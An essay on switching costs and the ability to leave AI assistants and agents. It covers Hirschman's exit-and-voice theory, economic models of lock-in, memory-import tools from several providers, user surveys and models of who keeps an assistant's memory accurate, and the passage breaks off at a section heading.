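# Keeping the Ability to Leave AI Systems as Dependence Grows

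## Exit, voice and switching costs

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to write, program, look things up and talk over their troubles. Companies use them for customer service and software development, and public agencies use AI systems to sort applications and read documents. Much of this reliance is useful, which is why it grows. But someone who has worked with one assistant for two years has files and habits tied to it, and may not have kept up the older way of doing the work. If the company then raises the price, changes how the assistant behaves or retires it, that person needs either an alternative or a way to get the company to listen.

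Economists have studied switching costs, the costs of going elsewhere, since the 1980s. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines how customers, members and citizens choose between leaving and making themselves heard when an organisation they depend on gets worse. In Hirschman's terms, *exit* means leaving a product, provider or institution, or ceasing to use it. *Voice* means trying to change it through complaint, protest, negotiation or voting. *Loyalty* is attachment that delays exit and can give voice time to work.

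### Leaving, refusing and correcting

A person can leave an AI system by *changing provider*, which means replacing it with another AI system, or by *doing without AI*, which means performing the task by human or conventional means. Either can be easy when the other is hard. A translator who is unhappy with one assistant can open an account with a competitor the same afternoon, but going back to unaided translation takes time, reference works and a skill kept in practice. A shop that has built up years of stored instructions for its product descriptions may need a week to move them to a rival, but its owner can still write a description by hand. When something affects every provider at once, such as an industry-wide price rise or a legal ban, changing provider does not help and only the conventional method remains.

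Refusing and correcting differ from leaving because the relationship continues. A loan applicant who asks for a human to decide the case is refusing the software's decision, but still wants the loan from that bank. A person who gets a false entry removed from an assistant's stored notes, or a wrong decision reversed, is correcting. Refusal is a partial form of exit and correction is a form of voice, but these terms fit only roughly. The loan applicant, for example, never chose the bank's software, doesn't pay for it and has no subscription to cancel.

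Several features of AI products affect how hard they are to leave. *AI memory* is information about a user that an assistant stores between conversations and uses in later ones. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and accounts on a user's behalf, so leaving it may mean disconnecting it from a mailbox, a calendar and a payment card. *Portability* is the ability to take data or settings out of one service and use them in another. *Interoperability* goes further by letting competing services work with the same data, devices or tools while a person is using both. Some people avoid choosing a single service by *multi-homing*, which means regularly using two or more competing services. A model has *open weights* if anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's servers. The developer cannot withdraw copies already in circulation, but running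 one takes hardware and some technical skill.

A right to leave may be worth little in practice. *Meaningful exit* requires that a way out exists, that the user knows of it and can afford it, that it works in time, and that it leaves the user with a usable fallback. A data export that takes thirty days does not help a hospital whose system fails tonight. A company that has dismissed its call-centre staff may know that it can cancel its AI contract immediately and free of charge, but it still lacks a meaningful exit because nobody would be left to answer the telephone.

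### The Nigerian railways

Hirschman's theory began with a puzzle about the Nigerian state railway. In the 1960s it carried groundnuts some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports of Lagos and Port Harcourt. Trains are best suited to long hauls of heavy goods, yet the railway was losing this business to lorries. Its service stayed bad, and Hirschman came to think that competition from the lorries was part of the reason. Economists would usually expect the opposite, because losing customers and revenue should push managers to improve the service.

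The government covered the railway's losses, so managers had little reason to fear falling revenue. Complaints might still have moved them, but the customers who would have complained hardest had already switched to lorries. Suppose that unpunctual trains cost one shipper $50 a load in spoiled goods, a second shipper $20 and a third $5, and that sending a load by lorry costs $30 more than sending it by train. Only the first shipper leaves, and that shipper has the most to gain from a better railway and could probably explain best what was wrong with it. The two who stay have less reason to complain.

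When the price of a service rises, everyone pays the same extra amount, and the customers who valued it least leave first. But the first to leave when quality falls may be those who valued it most, provided they can find something better at a price they will pay. Hirschman saw this in public schools, where the parents who care most about standards, and have the money, move their children to private schools. The public school then loses the people who used to turn up at meetings, and officials may even welcome having fewer complaints.

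Nigeria's railway declined for decades. Adenigbo, Elesho and colleagues (2026) describe late trains, theft, overcrowding and passengers riding on the roofs, and report that customers gradually switched to the roads until services collapsed. The case shows that a steady loss of customers can continue for decades without leading to repair. It does not prove Hirschman's mechanism, because the railway had many other problems over those years.

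Hirschman thought that being able to leave makes people less willing to complain but gives their complaints more force. A manager can ignore a customer who has no alternative without losing that customer's business. Preventing people from leaving might therefore lead to more complaints, but managers would have less reason to act on them.

The political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder modelled this point as a formal game in 2017. A government takes something from a citizen, such as a new tax. The citizen can leave, protest, which takes effort, or put up with it. The government gives way only if it values the citizen's staying more than what it took, and only if the citizen would be better off leaving than putting up with the loss. Without a credible exit, protest achieves nothing in this game, so a sensible citizen doesn't protest. Their example is the Wallenberg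 family, which controlled about 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the capital could go abroad, and the family hardly had to protest.

A good objection is that the game treats politics as a fight over a fixed sum and assumes that people with a common grievance have already organised. Organising is usually the hard part, and the lack of an exit can help with it. Luis Medina, who studies collective action, imagines a dictator considering a fivefold increase in the price of water. Nobody can stop drinking water or buy it elsewhere, so others soon join the first protesters. If that is right, voice can be strong when exit is either very easy or impossible. It is weakest in between, as in the case of the railway, where the best-placed people leave and the rest are too scattered to organise.

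The objection carries more weight for governments than for companies. Citizens who cannot emigrate may still be able to vote their government out. Customers who cannot leave a company can complain publicly and perhaps turn to a regulator or a court. That may be enough, particularly if the company wants new customers who are watching how it treats existing ones, but it is not guaranteed to be.

Loyalty can keep the most demanding customers from leaving for a while, which gives them time to press for improvement. Their threat to leave also carries more weight because everyone knows they would rather stay. Hirschman thought loyalty was most useful where it looks least rational, between close substitutes, because people would otherwise leave at the slightest decline. He also recognised that an organisation can cultivate loyalty to keep people from complaining as well as from leaving. The philosopher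 Brian Barry objected in 1974 that loyalty was an "ad hoc equation-filler", something Hirschman could bring in to explain whatever happened. Barry also pointed out that leaving and complaining are separate decisions, so a theory that treats them as alternatives misses people who complain as they leave and people who stay without complaining.

### The decision to change provider

Hirschman never put his theory in mathematical form. Economists who study switching costs have modeled the decision to leave mathematically, but their work explains much less about voice.

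Under the definition in *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a consumer faces a switching cost when moving to a new seller means repeating an investment already made in the old one. The investment may be equipment, a relationship or the effort of learning a product. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives everyday examples, such as closing one bank account and opening another, learning a new software package, or giving up the free flights promised by an airline's loyalty scheme. For AI, it makes sense to use the term broadly, for everything a user loses or spends by changing provider, including money, time, data, relearning and risk.

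Some switching costs never appear on a bill. Farrell and Klemperer cite Matthew Shum's estimate that American households changing their brand of breakfast cereal behaved as if the change cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Cereal needs no relearning and stores no data, so habit alone seems to account for much of this cost.

Let *v* be the monthly value a user gets from the current provider, after paying for it, and *w* the monthly value the same user would get from a rival, again after paying. Let *T* be the number of months over which the user counts the gain and *s* the switching cost. The user changes provider when

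*T*(*w* − *v*) > *s*.

*Lock-in* occurs when the rival is better (*w* > *v*) but the gain from switching over the whole horizon is less than *s*, so the user rationally stays.

Suppose two assistants are equally good and cost the same. Switching takes 12 hours of relearning, and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, so *s* is $360. If the user looks 12 months ahead, the current provider can make its terms worse by up to $30 a month, by charging more or giving less, before the user has a reason to leave, because 12 times $30 is $360. Until that point, having an equally good rival doesn't protect the user.

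How long users expect to benefit from switching matters as much as the cost of switching. Users who expect the market to look different in three months will count only three months of gain, so a provider can worsen its terms by $120 a month before they leave. Frequent new models give users more reasons to consider switching, but also lead them to expect a shorter benefit from any one switch.

Doubt about the rival has a similar effect. If the user in the example thinks the rival's advantage has only an even chance of being real, and otherwise expects no difference, the worsening they will tolerate doubles to $60 a month. Multi-homing, or using both assistants regularly, lowers the switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish the costs of learning a product from the costs of the transaction itself, and a person who has learned both products can move between them without having to learn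 either one again. If multi-homing cuts the 12 hours to two, the switching cost drops to $60 and the worsening the user will tolerate drops to $5 a month.

So far *s* has stayed fixed, which is unrealistic for AI. An assistant with memory accumulates facts about the user, and an agent accumulates connections, permissions and instructions. Suppose each month of use adds material that would cost the user $20 to rebuild elsewhere. Then *s* grows from $360 to $600 after one year and to $840 after two.

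| Time with the provider | Switching cost | Tolerated worsening per month, 3-month horizon | 12-month horizon | 36-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $360 | $120 | $30 | $10 |
| After one year | $600 | $200 | $50 | $17 |
| After two years | $840 | $280 | $70 | $23 |

*Illustrative figures, rounded to the dollar.*

A table like this describes a user who knows everything relevant to the choice. Farrell and Klemperer assume, as a simplification, that consumers know of every product and its quality before they buy. A user of an AI assistant may not notice that it has got worse, because its answers vary from day to day anyway, and may not have heard that a rival has improved. Surveys of how often people switch chatbots can therefore mislead, because a low rate may reflect high switching costs, contentment or ignorance.

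### The decision to do without AI

The same reasoning applies to giving up AI. Let *h* be the monthly value of doing the task without AI, net of the extra labour, and *r* the one-off cost of going back, which might include retraining, hiring and relearning the old procedure. The user gives up AI when *T*(*h* − *v*) is greater than *r*.

Suppose the assistant is worth $200 a month to a user and the conventional method $140, ignoring *r* for now. The terms have to worsen by more than $60 a month before the conventional method is the better choice. If the user's skill fades through lack of practice, and *h* falls by $5 a month, then after a year the conventional method is worth only $80, and the terms have to worsen by more than $120 a month before the user would go back to it. Economists and sociologists use the term *deskilling* for the loss of a human skill, or the failure to acquire it,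 because a machine does the work. There is some evidence from doctors, students and programmers on how fast this happens.

While a comparable rival is available, a provider has to stay within the lower of the two limits. In the example, that is the $30 a month at which the user would change provider, and the user's fading skill doesn't affect it. The user may not notice the loss of skill. The loss matters when the rivals worsen their terms at the same time, depend on the same failed supplier, or fall under the same ban, because the only remaining limit is then the one that has been rising each month as the skill fades.

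Making it easier to switch between AI providers can leave people just as unable to do without AI. It might even make them more dependent, if an office decides that because it can switch easily, it no longer needs anyone who knows how to do the work without AI.

### Bargains first, higher prices later

The discussion so far has treated the provider's behaviour as fixed. But a company that knows that customers will find it hard to leave can plan for that, and so can its competitors.

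Klemperer set out the standard result in 1987 and surveyed the work that followed in 1995. Farrell and Klemperer give the simplest version, in which two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs each firm *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and neither firm can commit in advance to a second-period price. By the second period, the customer already belongs to one of the firms and would have to spend *s* to switch. The other firm can't charge less than *c*₂ without losing money, so the incumbent charges just under *c*₂ + *s* and keeps the customer.

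Both firms foresee this in the first period. Because winning the customer now is worth *s* later, each is willing to sell at a loss of up to *s*, and competition drives the first price down to *c*₁ − *s*. For example, if serving the customer costs a firm $20 in each period and switching would cost the customer $15, the customer pays $5 at first and then $35. The total is $40, the same as without a switching cost. This holds even if the customer does not foresee the higher second price, as long as the firms are alike, because they compete the first price down either way.

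So in this simple case, the low price at the start offsets the high price later. Klemperer did not think real markets usually turn out so well. Low introductory prices attract people who take the bargain and leave. If the first price would have to be negative, it is hard to offer. Firms may spend the expected profit on advertising, which does nothing for the customer. The prices also distort how much people use. In Klemperer's example, a cheap printer with expensive ink leads people to buy a better printer than they need and then print too little.

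A firm with locked-in customers can also profit from them by letting quality slip while keeping the price the same. Farrell and Klemperer observe that fixing the price in advance does not solve the problem if quality is hard to write into a contract. For AI assistants, declining quality may be a more relevant worry than rising prices. A subscriber can see a price rise on a bank statement, but a smaller model behind the same name, a tighter usage limit or a slower reply is harder to detect, and much harder than a price to put into a contract.

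When a firm has to charge old and new customers the same price, it must weigh the profit from old customers against the chance of winning new ones. Large firms tend to keep prices high because a price cut would apply to all their existing customers. Those high prices can protect smaller rivals. New customers know that a low price today may not last, so they give it less weight. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs usually raise prices in such markets, though they allow an exception where customers expect a price cut to last longer than their own tastes.

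An American company with a toll-free number could not at first keep it when changing carriers, which made leaving expensive if its customers knew the number by heart. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* found that when the numbers became portable, AT&T and MCI responded by cutting their prices, and cut them more on large contracts, where switching had probably been harder. The market was growing fast at the time, which should have given the carriers a strong reason to keep prices low and win new customers, but the profit from existing customers had evidently mattered more.

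### When switching costs lower prices

The opposite can also happen. In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2006, final version 2009), Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi noted that an influential earlier model by Alan Beggs and Klemperer assumed complete lock-in, with customers never switching after their first purchase. Real shoppers sometimes change brands, so Dubé and colleagues built a model with no final period, in which products differ, tastes vary from one purchase to the next, and customers can leave despite the cost. Firms in the model look ahead and set prices according to which firm the shopper currently buys from.

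The researchers solved the model by computer and found that average prices first fell as switching costs rose from zero, then climbed. In their basic example, which has two firms and a production cost of 0.5, a switching cost of 3 kept the customer loyal 77 per cent of the time, yet the average price was still lower than with no switching cost. It became higher only when the switching cost exceeded 4. To check whether such values occur in practice, they used purchase records for refrigerated orange juice and margarine, and estimated switching costs at 15 to 60 per cent of the purchase price. At those levels, simulated prices were lower than without switching costs, and they remained lower when the researchers made the costs several times larger.

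*Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices* (Cabral, 2012) makes the reason easier to see with algebra for a similar market, in which sellers can charge each customer a separate price. A small switching cost lets the current seller charge a little more and forces the rival to charge a little less. When the switching cost is near zero, each makes about half the sales, so the two changes cancel out in the average price. But both sellers also have a new reason to cut prices, because a customer won today is a bit more likely to stay tomorrow. Nothing offsets these cuts, so the average price falls. As the switching cost grows, the current seller makes more of the sales at the higher price, and beyond some point this outweighs the effects that lower the average.

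These findings are compatible because they hold under different conditions. Switching costs raise prices when they are large, when products are otherwise identical, or when firms consider only the current period. In simulations by Dubé and colleagues, short-sighted firms always charged more as switching costs rose. Switching costs tend to lower prices when they are modest and evenly matched firms with distinct products care about future sales. Cabral writes that switching costs "amplify" market competitiveness, making competitive markets more competitive and concentrated markets less so. *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, by Fabra and Garcia, reaches a related conclusion about how markets change over time. A dominant firm gradually loses market share because it charges higher prices, and switching costs slow this loss. In the long run, when firms are more equal, competition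 becomes fiercer. Fabra and Garcia would worry about switching costs only in concentrated markets.

It is hard to say which of these describes AI assistants. Providers compete hard for new users and their products differ, which favours low prices, but the size of the switching cost favours higher ones. The $360 of relearning in the earlier example is eighteen times a monthly fee of $20, whereas the orange juice drinkers behaved as if changing brands cost them at most 60 per cent of the price of a carton. The example is invented and a month's subscription is not directly comparable to a carton of juice, but the gap is wide enough to make it risky to apply the orange juice result to assistants. The models also assume a constant switching cost, which does not hold for an assistant that remembers its users.

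Even where the average price falls, not everyone pays the average. In Dubé and colleagues' basic example, the firm that already had the customer raised its price as the switching cost grew, while the other firm lowered its price, which benefited new customers and people willing to switch. A person who has to stay with one provider may therefore not benefit from a lower average price.

### Ordinary reliance and harmful dependence

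Everyone depends on banks, power stations and surgeons' training, and hardly anyone would be better off without them. Switching costs often come from investments that were worth making. AI memory, for example, raises *v* because the assistant no longer needs to ask about the user's job or allergies, but it also raises *s* because a rival would have to ask. The user may still gain on balance. Portability, where it works, would let the user keep most of the convenience with a lower switching cost.

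How much people use a system is also a poor measure of how hard it is to leave. A translator might use an assistant on every job but keep all glossaries in ordinary files, and so could switch to a competitor within days. A clinic that uses AI only for appointments would have more trouble leaving if the system held the only complete list of its patients.

In economics, the source of a switching cost is one clue to whether dependence is harmful. Some relearning is unavoidable, but firms also create obstacles that burden customers without benefiting them. Klemperer cites Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that competitors' blades would not fit, and Kodak, which tried to keep independent repair firms away from its photocopiers.

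Whether the outcome is fair also depends on who got the low early price. In the two-period model it can be fair because the person who pays too much later is the one who paid too little earlier. Farrell and Klemperer point out that distribution becomes a concern again when these are different people, as they often are with AI. A company negotiates the discount, and its employees have to work with the system afterwards. A public agency picks the supplier, and the applicant whose file the software misreads had no part in the deal and no share in the saving. Competition between providers does little for such people because they don't choose the provider.

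The value of a fallback shows only when something goes wrong. Suppose an AI system saves an office $500 a month, but once in three years it fails for long enough to matter. The failure costs $30,000 without a fallback, or $3,000 if staff still know the manual procedure. Keeping them in practice costs $100 a month. Over three years, the office comes out $11,400 ahead if it keeps the fallback and loses $12,000 if it doesn't. Yet in 35 of the 36 months, an office without a fallback looks better run because it is saving the extra $100.

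## Moving from one chatbot to another

Chatbots should be among the easier AI systems to leave. Subscriptions run month to month, most rivals have a free version, and they all do roughly the same work. But a new chatbot lacks the memory that the old one has built up. Android Authority wrote in March 2026 that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep its memory of them and their chat history. Google seems to agree. In *Make the switch*, the company's announcement of its import tools, Sanglaji wrote that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting".

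### What a user can take along

A freelance editor who has used ChatGPT for two years might want to move to Claude or Gemini. The ChatGPT account holds transcripts of past conversations, the editor's custom instructions (such as a request for British spelling), and the assistant's memory of the editor.

Transcripts are easy to export. ChatGPT and Claude both have an export button in their settings and email the user a download link. Anthropic and Google offer a workaround for moving the memory. Each supplies a prompt that the user pastes into ChatGPT, which replies with a list of what it has stored, and the user copies that list into the new assistant. The prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* covers standing instructions, personal details, projects, tools and past corrections, so the list also includes custom instructions. Anthropic says on its sales page, *Switch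 to Claude without starting over*, that the whole process takes under a minute.

This method needs no cooperation from the old provider. But a language model writes the list, and it can leave things out or reword them. Anthropic's prompt ends with a request to confirm that the list is complete, which the same model answers. Claude then picks out what to keep. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. Claude would probably keep the editor's house style and deadlines, but it might drop a note about a bad knee, which the editor would then have to add by hand.

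Claude's import also does not transfer conversations. AllThings.How, a site of how-to guides, suggests that heavy users request a full export from ChatGPT, which can take up to a day, and work through it with Claude's desktop application. They also have to re-upload the documents from each ChatGPT project.

Google lets users import chat transcripts as well as memory lists. According to its help page, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, a user can upload five ZIP files a day, each up to 5 gigabytes, and continue the old chats in Gemini. The tools are only for adults with personal accounts, which excludes work and school accounts. The help page also excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, although Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces the same tools for British users. Google's *ICYMI* (2026), a reminder posted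 in November, still covers both kinds of import.

*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta also accepts chat files from other services. OpenAI has concentrated on agents, whose working state is harder to move than a chatbot's notes. Since August 2026, its desktop application has been able to import projects, conversations, skills and plugins from Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Cursor, according to *ChatGPT Work et Codex permettent désormais aux utilisateurs d'importer des projets*, on the French site Developpez.com. To bring only ordinary memories to ChatGPT, a user can paste them into a conversation and ask it to remember them.

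The editor would lose some things that were never in a file, such as two years' experience of which requests ChatGPT tends to misread, and perhaps a writing style they like. A transfer also leaves data in the old account. People who leave Claude can reset its memory, but Anthropic warns that this permanently deletes everything, so it makes sense to check the import first. Users also have to find the transfer tools. *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026) described the move as simple for people who know where to look.

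### Leaving some of it behind

Two years of conversations may mention an illness, a debt and a family quarrel as well as the editing work. The editor can cut lines from a memory list before pasting it in, but can hardly do the same with thousands of transcripts. Anything the editor uploads to Gemini comes under Google's terms, which allow Google to train its models on imported chats.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation, built a free tool called Selective Memory that helps people remove sensitive material from their chat history before moving it to another chatbot. It reads an export file from ChatGPT or Claude on the user's computer and uses keywords and simple patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user chooses which conversations to keep, blacks out details where necessary,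 and saves the cleaned file.

The tool lowers the privacy risk of moving but makes the move slower, because users have to install the programming language Python and go through their conversations one by one. Tech and Social Cohesion points out that fixed categories miss local dangers. In Goma or Aleppo, a mention of someone's ethnicity or of a protest may be more dangerous than a medical record, and a readable archive on a phone could get its owner arrested at a checkpoint. CDT presents the tool as a demonstration meant to push AI companies to build the same choices into their own products.

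### Two surveys of chatbot users

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had recently used an AI assistant. Zou works for Profound, which sells businesses data on how AI assistants present their brands. The respondents came from the online panel Prolific, and Zou weighted their answers to match the age and education of American AI users. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent, Gemini for 25 per cent and Claude for 7 per cent. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 per cent used different assistants for different tasks.

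Awan, Munaf and Noor concluded in *Beyond Benchmarks* (March 2026) that switching costs are "negligible". They collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through Reddit groups and professional networks. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers on this point, 82 per cent had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 53 per cent at least three.

The surveys found similar shares of people who have tried a second assistant, but they differ in what else they measured. Awan and colleagues did not ask how hard it would be to switch. They inferred that switching is easy because so many people use several assistants and anyone can open another browser tab. But being able to open another tab shows only that a rival is easy to try. A person may ask Gemini for a picture now and then while keeping two years of work in ChatGPT.

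Zou's 43 per cent measures reliance, counting people who named at least two different main assistants across six kinds of task, such as Claude for coding and ChatGPT for personal advice. It misses people who put the same question to two assistants to compare the answers. Counting everyone who used more than one assistant would give a higher figure from the same data. In the month before the survey, 86 per cent of respondents had used ChatGPT and 77 per cent had used Gemini, so at least 63 per cent had used both.

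The samples differ as well. Nearly 80 per cent of Awan and colleagues' sample used AI daily or almost daily, and more than a quarter were software developers. These people probably know how to export a file and enjoy trying new models. Awan and colleagues acknowledge that casual users are underrepresented. Zou's sample is a better guide to American users in general, though people who take paid online surveys may also be better with software than most.

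Neither survey can separate lock-in from contentment, but one pattern in Zou's data counts against switching costs as the main explanation. People whose main assistant was Gemini rated switching costs lower than any other group did as a reason for their choice, at 2.9 out of 5. Yet they were also the least likely to route tasks to a second assistant: 38 per cent did so, compared with 51 per cent of Claude's main users. If switching costs kept people with one assistant, Gemini's main users should have been the most likely to use a second. These are self-reported averages, but they fit habit or contentment better than lock-in.

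People may also stay with their current chatbot because they doubt its rivals. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41 per cent ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 per cent of its users. Either using Claude raises trust or people who already trust it are more likely to try it, and Zou's data don't show which. If using it raises trust, a memory import won't help much, because hesitant users have to try the rival before they have any reason to import anything.

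Awan and colleagues asked people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if its price rose by 25 per cent. Of 69 respondents, 44 per cent would keep their plan, 22 per cent would downgrade, 20 per cent would change provider and 14 per cent would stop using AI tools. On a $20 subscription, the rise is $5 a month. Someone who looks 12 months ahead and would switch to an equally good rival to save that amount must have a switching cost below $60, far less than the $360 in the earlier example. But only about 14 people said they would change provider, and people who say they would switch may not do it.

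### Memory as a source of power

The argument that memory could become a serious hold on users comes from theory. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, start from the fact that both people in a human relationship forget. Forgetting lets them forgive each other and change, and it limits how far either can use the past against the other. An AI company, by contrast, can store a shared history for years, search it, and connect what a user said about work with what they said about money. Dorri and Zwick call this imbalance *memory power asymmetry*.

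Dorri and Zwick expect dependence to develop in stages. First, the assistant reliably keeps track of what a user has promised, preferred and tried, so the user stops keeping track. Eventually the user can't manage the relationship without the assistant's record, though the company doesn't need the user's recollection. If the record can't be moved to another assistant, a user who leaves loses it. Dorri and Zwick predict that this will raise switching costs and help leading firms keep their market share, and that portability and common standards will weaken the effect.

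When a provider keeps records of past conversations and the user doesn't, the user could find it harder to contest decisions as well as to leave. For example, if a user disputes a refused loan, the provider can produce old conversations as evidence, while the user has no records of their own. An exported transcript would help here even if the user never changed provider.

Dorri and Zwick offer these as propositions for others to test and have no data of their own. They also assume that people stop keeping their own records. The freelance editor, who keeps every invoice and manuscript in ordinary folders, would lose some convenience by leaving but few records of past work.

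### Who keeps a memory accurate

Dorri and Zwick recommend portability as a remedy. But *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, September 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that making memories easier to move can, under some conditions, leave less memory worth moving.

The model concerns a memory that describes how a particular person makes decisions. Other companies can license it, and a travel firm might use it to plan that person's holidays. Copying the memory costs nothing, and any number of companies can use it at once, but it becomes outdated as the person changes. If the person's tastes carry over from one period to the next with strength *ρ*, the personal part of the memory keeps *ρ*² of its value each period. With *ρ* at 0.85, it loses 28 per cent each period.

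Keeping the memory accurate takes work from two sides. The user corrects mistakes and confirms what is still true, and the platform builds and runs the software that turns conversations into notes. Let *Q* be the stock of useful memory, *δ* the share that goes stale each period and *Y* the new memory that the two sides add. Next period's stock is then

(1 − *δ*)*Q* + *Y*.

Each side works harder the more it gains from a better memory. Call these gains the stakes, *w*ᵤ for the user and *w*ₚ for the platform, and let *k*ᵤ and *k*ₚ measure how productive each side's effort is. In the simplest version of the model,

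*Y* = *k*ᵤ*w*ᵤ + *k*ₚ*w*ₚ.

Users also stand to lose from a chatbot's memory, because a company with an accurate picture of someone can use it to manipulate that person or charge them more. Chen and colleagues assume that this harm grows with the accuracy of the memory and the number of companies using it. They call the harm from each use *λ*.

To compare forms of ownership, they leave aside any private benefit the two sides get and look only at licensing. If the platform owns the memory and keeps all the revenue, the user gets nothing from improving it except more exposure, and so does no work. If the user owns it and keeps all the revenue, the platform has no reason to do any engineering. Which is worse depends on the harm and on whose work matters more. User ownership does better when

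*k*ᵤ(1 − *λ*)⁴ > *k*ₚ(1 − 2*λ*).

When *λ* is 0.1, user ownership does better than platform ownership only if the user's effort is at least 1.22 times as productive as the platform's. When *λ* is 0.5 or higher, user ownership always does better. If the two are about equally productive, an arrangement that pays both sides for improvements beats either form of ownership. It still falls short of the ideal, because each side would do the amount of work that is best for everyone only if it received the full value of every improvement, and the two sides have to split that value.

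### Why wider use can shrink the stock

Suppose now that the platform keeps the licensing revenue and the user benefits from a good memory in daily use. If a share *n* of potential buyers license the memory, the platform's stake is *n*(1 − *n*), because it must lower the price to reach more buyers. The user's stake is the personal benefit minus *λn*, where *λ* is the harm. In this example, the personal benefit is 0.3, *λ* is 0.4, the platform's and user's efforts are equally productive, and a quarter of the stock becomes outdated each period.

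| Share of buyers using the memory | User's stake | Platform's stake | New memory each period | Long-run stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.92 |

*Illustrative figures in arbitrary units, calculated from the model's equations.*

A rule that raised the share of buyers from 30 to 70 per cent would immediately more than double the use of the existing memory. Over time the user would put in less effort, and the stock of memory would fall by about two-fifths, from 1.56 to 0.92. Total use would still be higher than before, since 70 per cent of 0.92 is more than 30 per cent of 1.56, but the memory each company used would contain less about the user.

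Chen and colleagues still want portability, but together with payments that cover the user's exposure. If the payments covered that exposure in full, the user's stake would no longer fall as more companies used the memory. Chen and colleagues also think platforms will not offer portability on their own, and that naming the user as owner changes little if the user can't move the memory or doesn't know what it reveals.

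Their result fits a market in licensed memories much better than the editor's move to Claude. The editor is taking a memory along for personal use and benefits from it after the move. If the editor also deletes the old copy, the number of companies holding the information doesn't increase. Portability might also make people more willing to correct their assistant's notes, because they would no longer lose that work when they leave.

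The result also depends on users doing work that they could stop doing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it would not hold if users contributed almost nothing. There are signs that users' contribution is shrinking. In *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, Gangwar (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT had begun to update its memories as time passes. It still needs conversations to learn from, but people have those for their own reasons, and would have most of them whether or not anyone licensed the results. They might keep quiet about sensitive matters, which would be a milder form of the same problem.

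Whether users hold back information depends on whether they know how companies use it. When people in Zou's survey chose between hypothetical subscriptions, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month and keeping the conversations out of training at $2.97. But about 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they wrote. Chen and colleagues assume in their main results that users know how companies use their memories. When they relax this assumption, inattentive users keep supplying good information, which protects the stock of memories but leaves those users exposed to harm they haven't noticed.

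The model also has only one platform, which gains nothing from portability. In practice, Anthropic, Google and Meta all offer import tools, probably because a company benefits when users can easily switch to it, even though it loses out when they can easily leave. A single-platform model cannot capture the benefit of attracting users from competitors. Chen and colleagues regard competition between platforms as the first thing to add.

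So far the depletion result has been tested only in a simulated economy. Across 36 settings, the model correctly predicted whether wider use would raise or lower the stock at 86 per cent of the points where it predicted a noticeable change. In the worst setting it did no better than chance. These results moderately support the mechanism under the model's own assumptions, but they don't show how much effort real users put in.

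### Does memory hold users now?

For most people who use a chatbot to ask questions and write, memory is probably a minor obstacle to switching today. They can copy the main points of what it remembers into a rival in minutes, and most have already tried a rival. In late 2025, when Awan and colleagues asked what people wished their favourite assistant did better, long-term memory was the second most common answer, after making images and video. One in ten of those who described a frustration complained of lost context. Users who wanted better memory are unlikely to have stayed because of it. Habit and satisfaction explain the figures at least as well.

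This could be wrong for heavy users. Nobody seems to have compared how readily people leave a chatbot when its memory is on and when it is off, or how many left before and after the import tools appeared. An average can also be unrepresentative of a minority who have years of projects in one account.

Assistants' memory has also improved since that survey, so users have more to lose by leaving. Today's transfers rely mostly on a written list, which works for a job title or a preference for short answers, but less well for what an assistant has picked up from thousands of exchanges, such as when an editor wants a sentence rewritten and when they want only a comma moved. Chen and colleagues show that no summary can be more useful than the history behind it, so a user who moves only the summary may lose more as the history grows. Importing full transcripts avoids part of that loss, provided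 the new assistant can learn as much from them as the old one did.

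## Moving work that AI agents do

A team of six developers might run a hotel-booking website with the help of coding agents. An agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and proposes changes for a developer to approve. It needs access keys for the repository (the shared store of the code and its history), the test servers and the list of reported bugs. At any moment, several tasks are half finished. One agent has spent three hours on a fault that sometimes books two guests into the same room, and has ruled out two explanations without changing any code. Then the agents' provider tightens its usage limits, and the team wants to move to a competitor.

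The code can stay in the team's own repository, where any agent can read it. But Batchu points out in *Agent session portability* that the conversation with the agent holds the context, such as what the developers asked for and where the work stopped. The repository doesn't show that anyone has looked into the double bookings, or which explanations the agent ruled out.

The team's standing instructions ("never edit the payments code without asking") are probably plain text files, which take seconds to copy, though someone may have tuned the wording to suit one model. Access keys should not move. The team has to issue new keys to the new agents and cancel the old ones, or the former provider's agents could still get in. Rules about what an agent may do without approval may exist only as settings in the old product. *What should survive when you change AI tools* (2026) lists five things that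 should move: these rules, the state of the project, reusable methods, coordination and evidence.

### What only the provider can read

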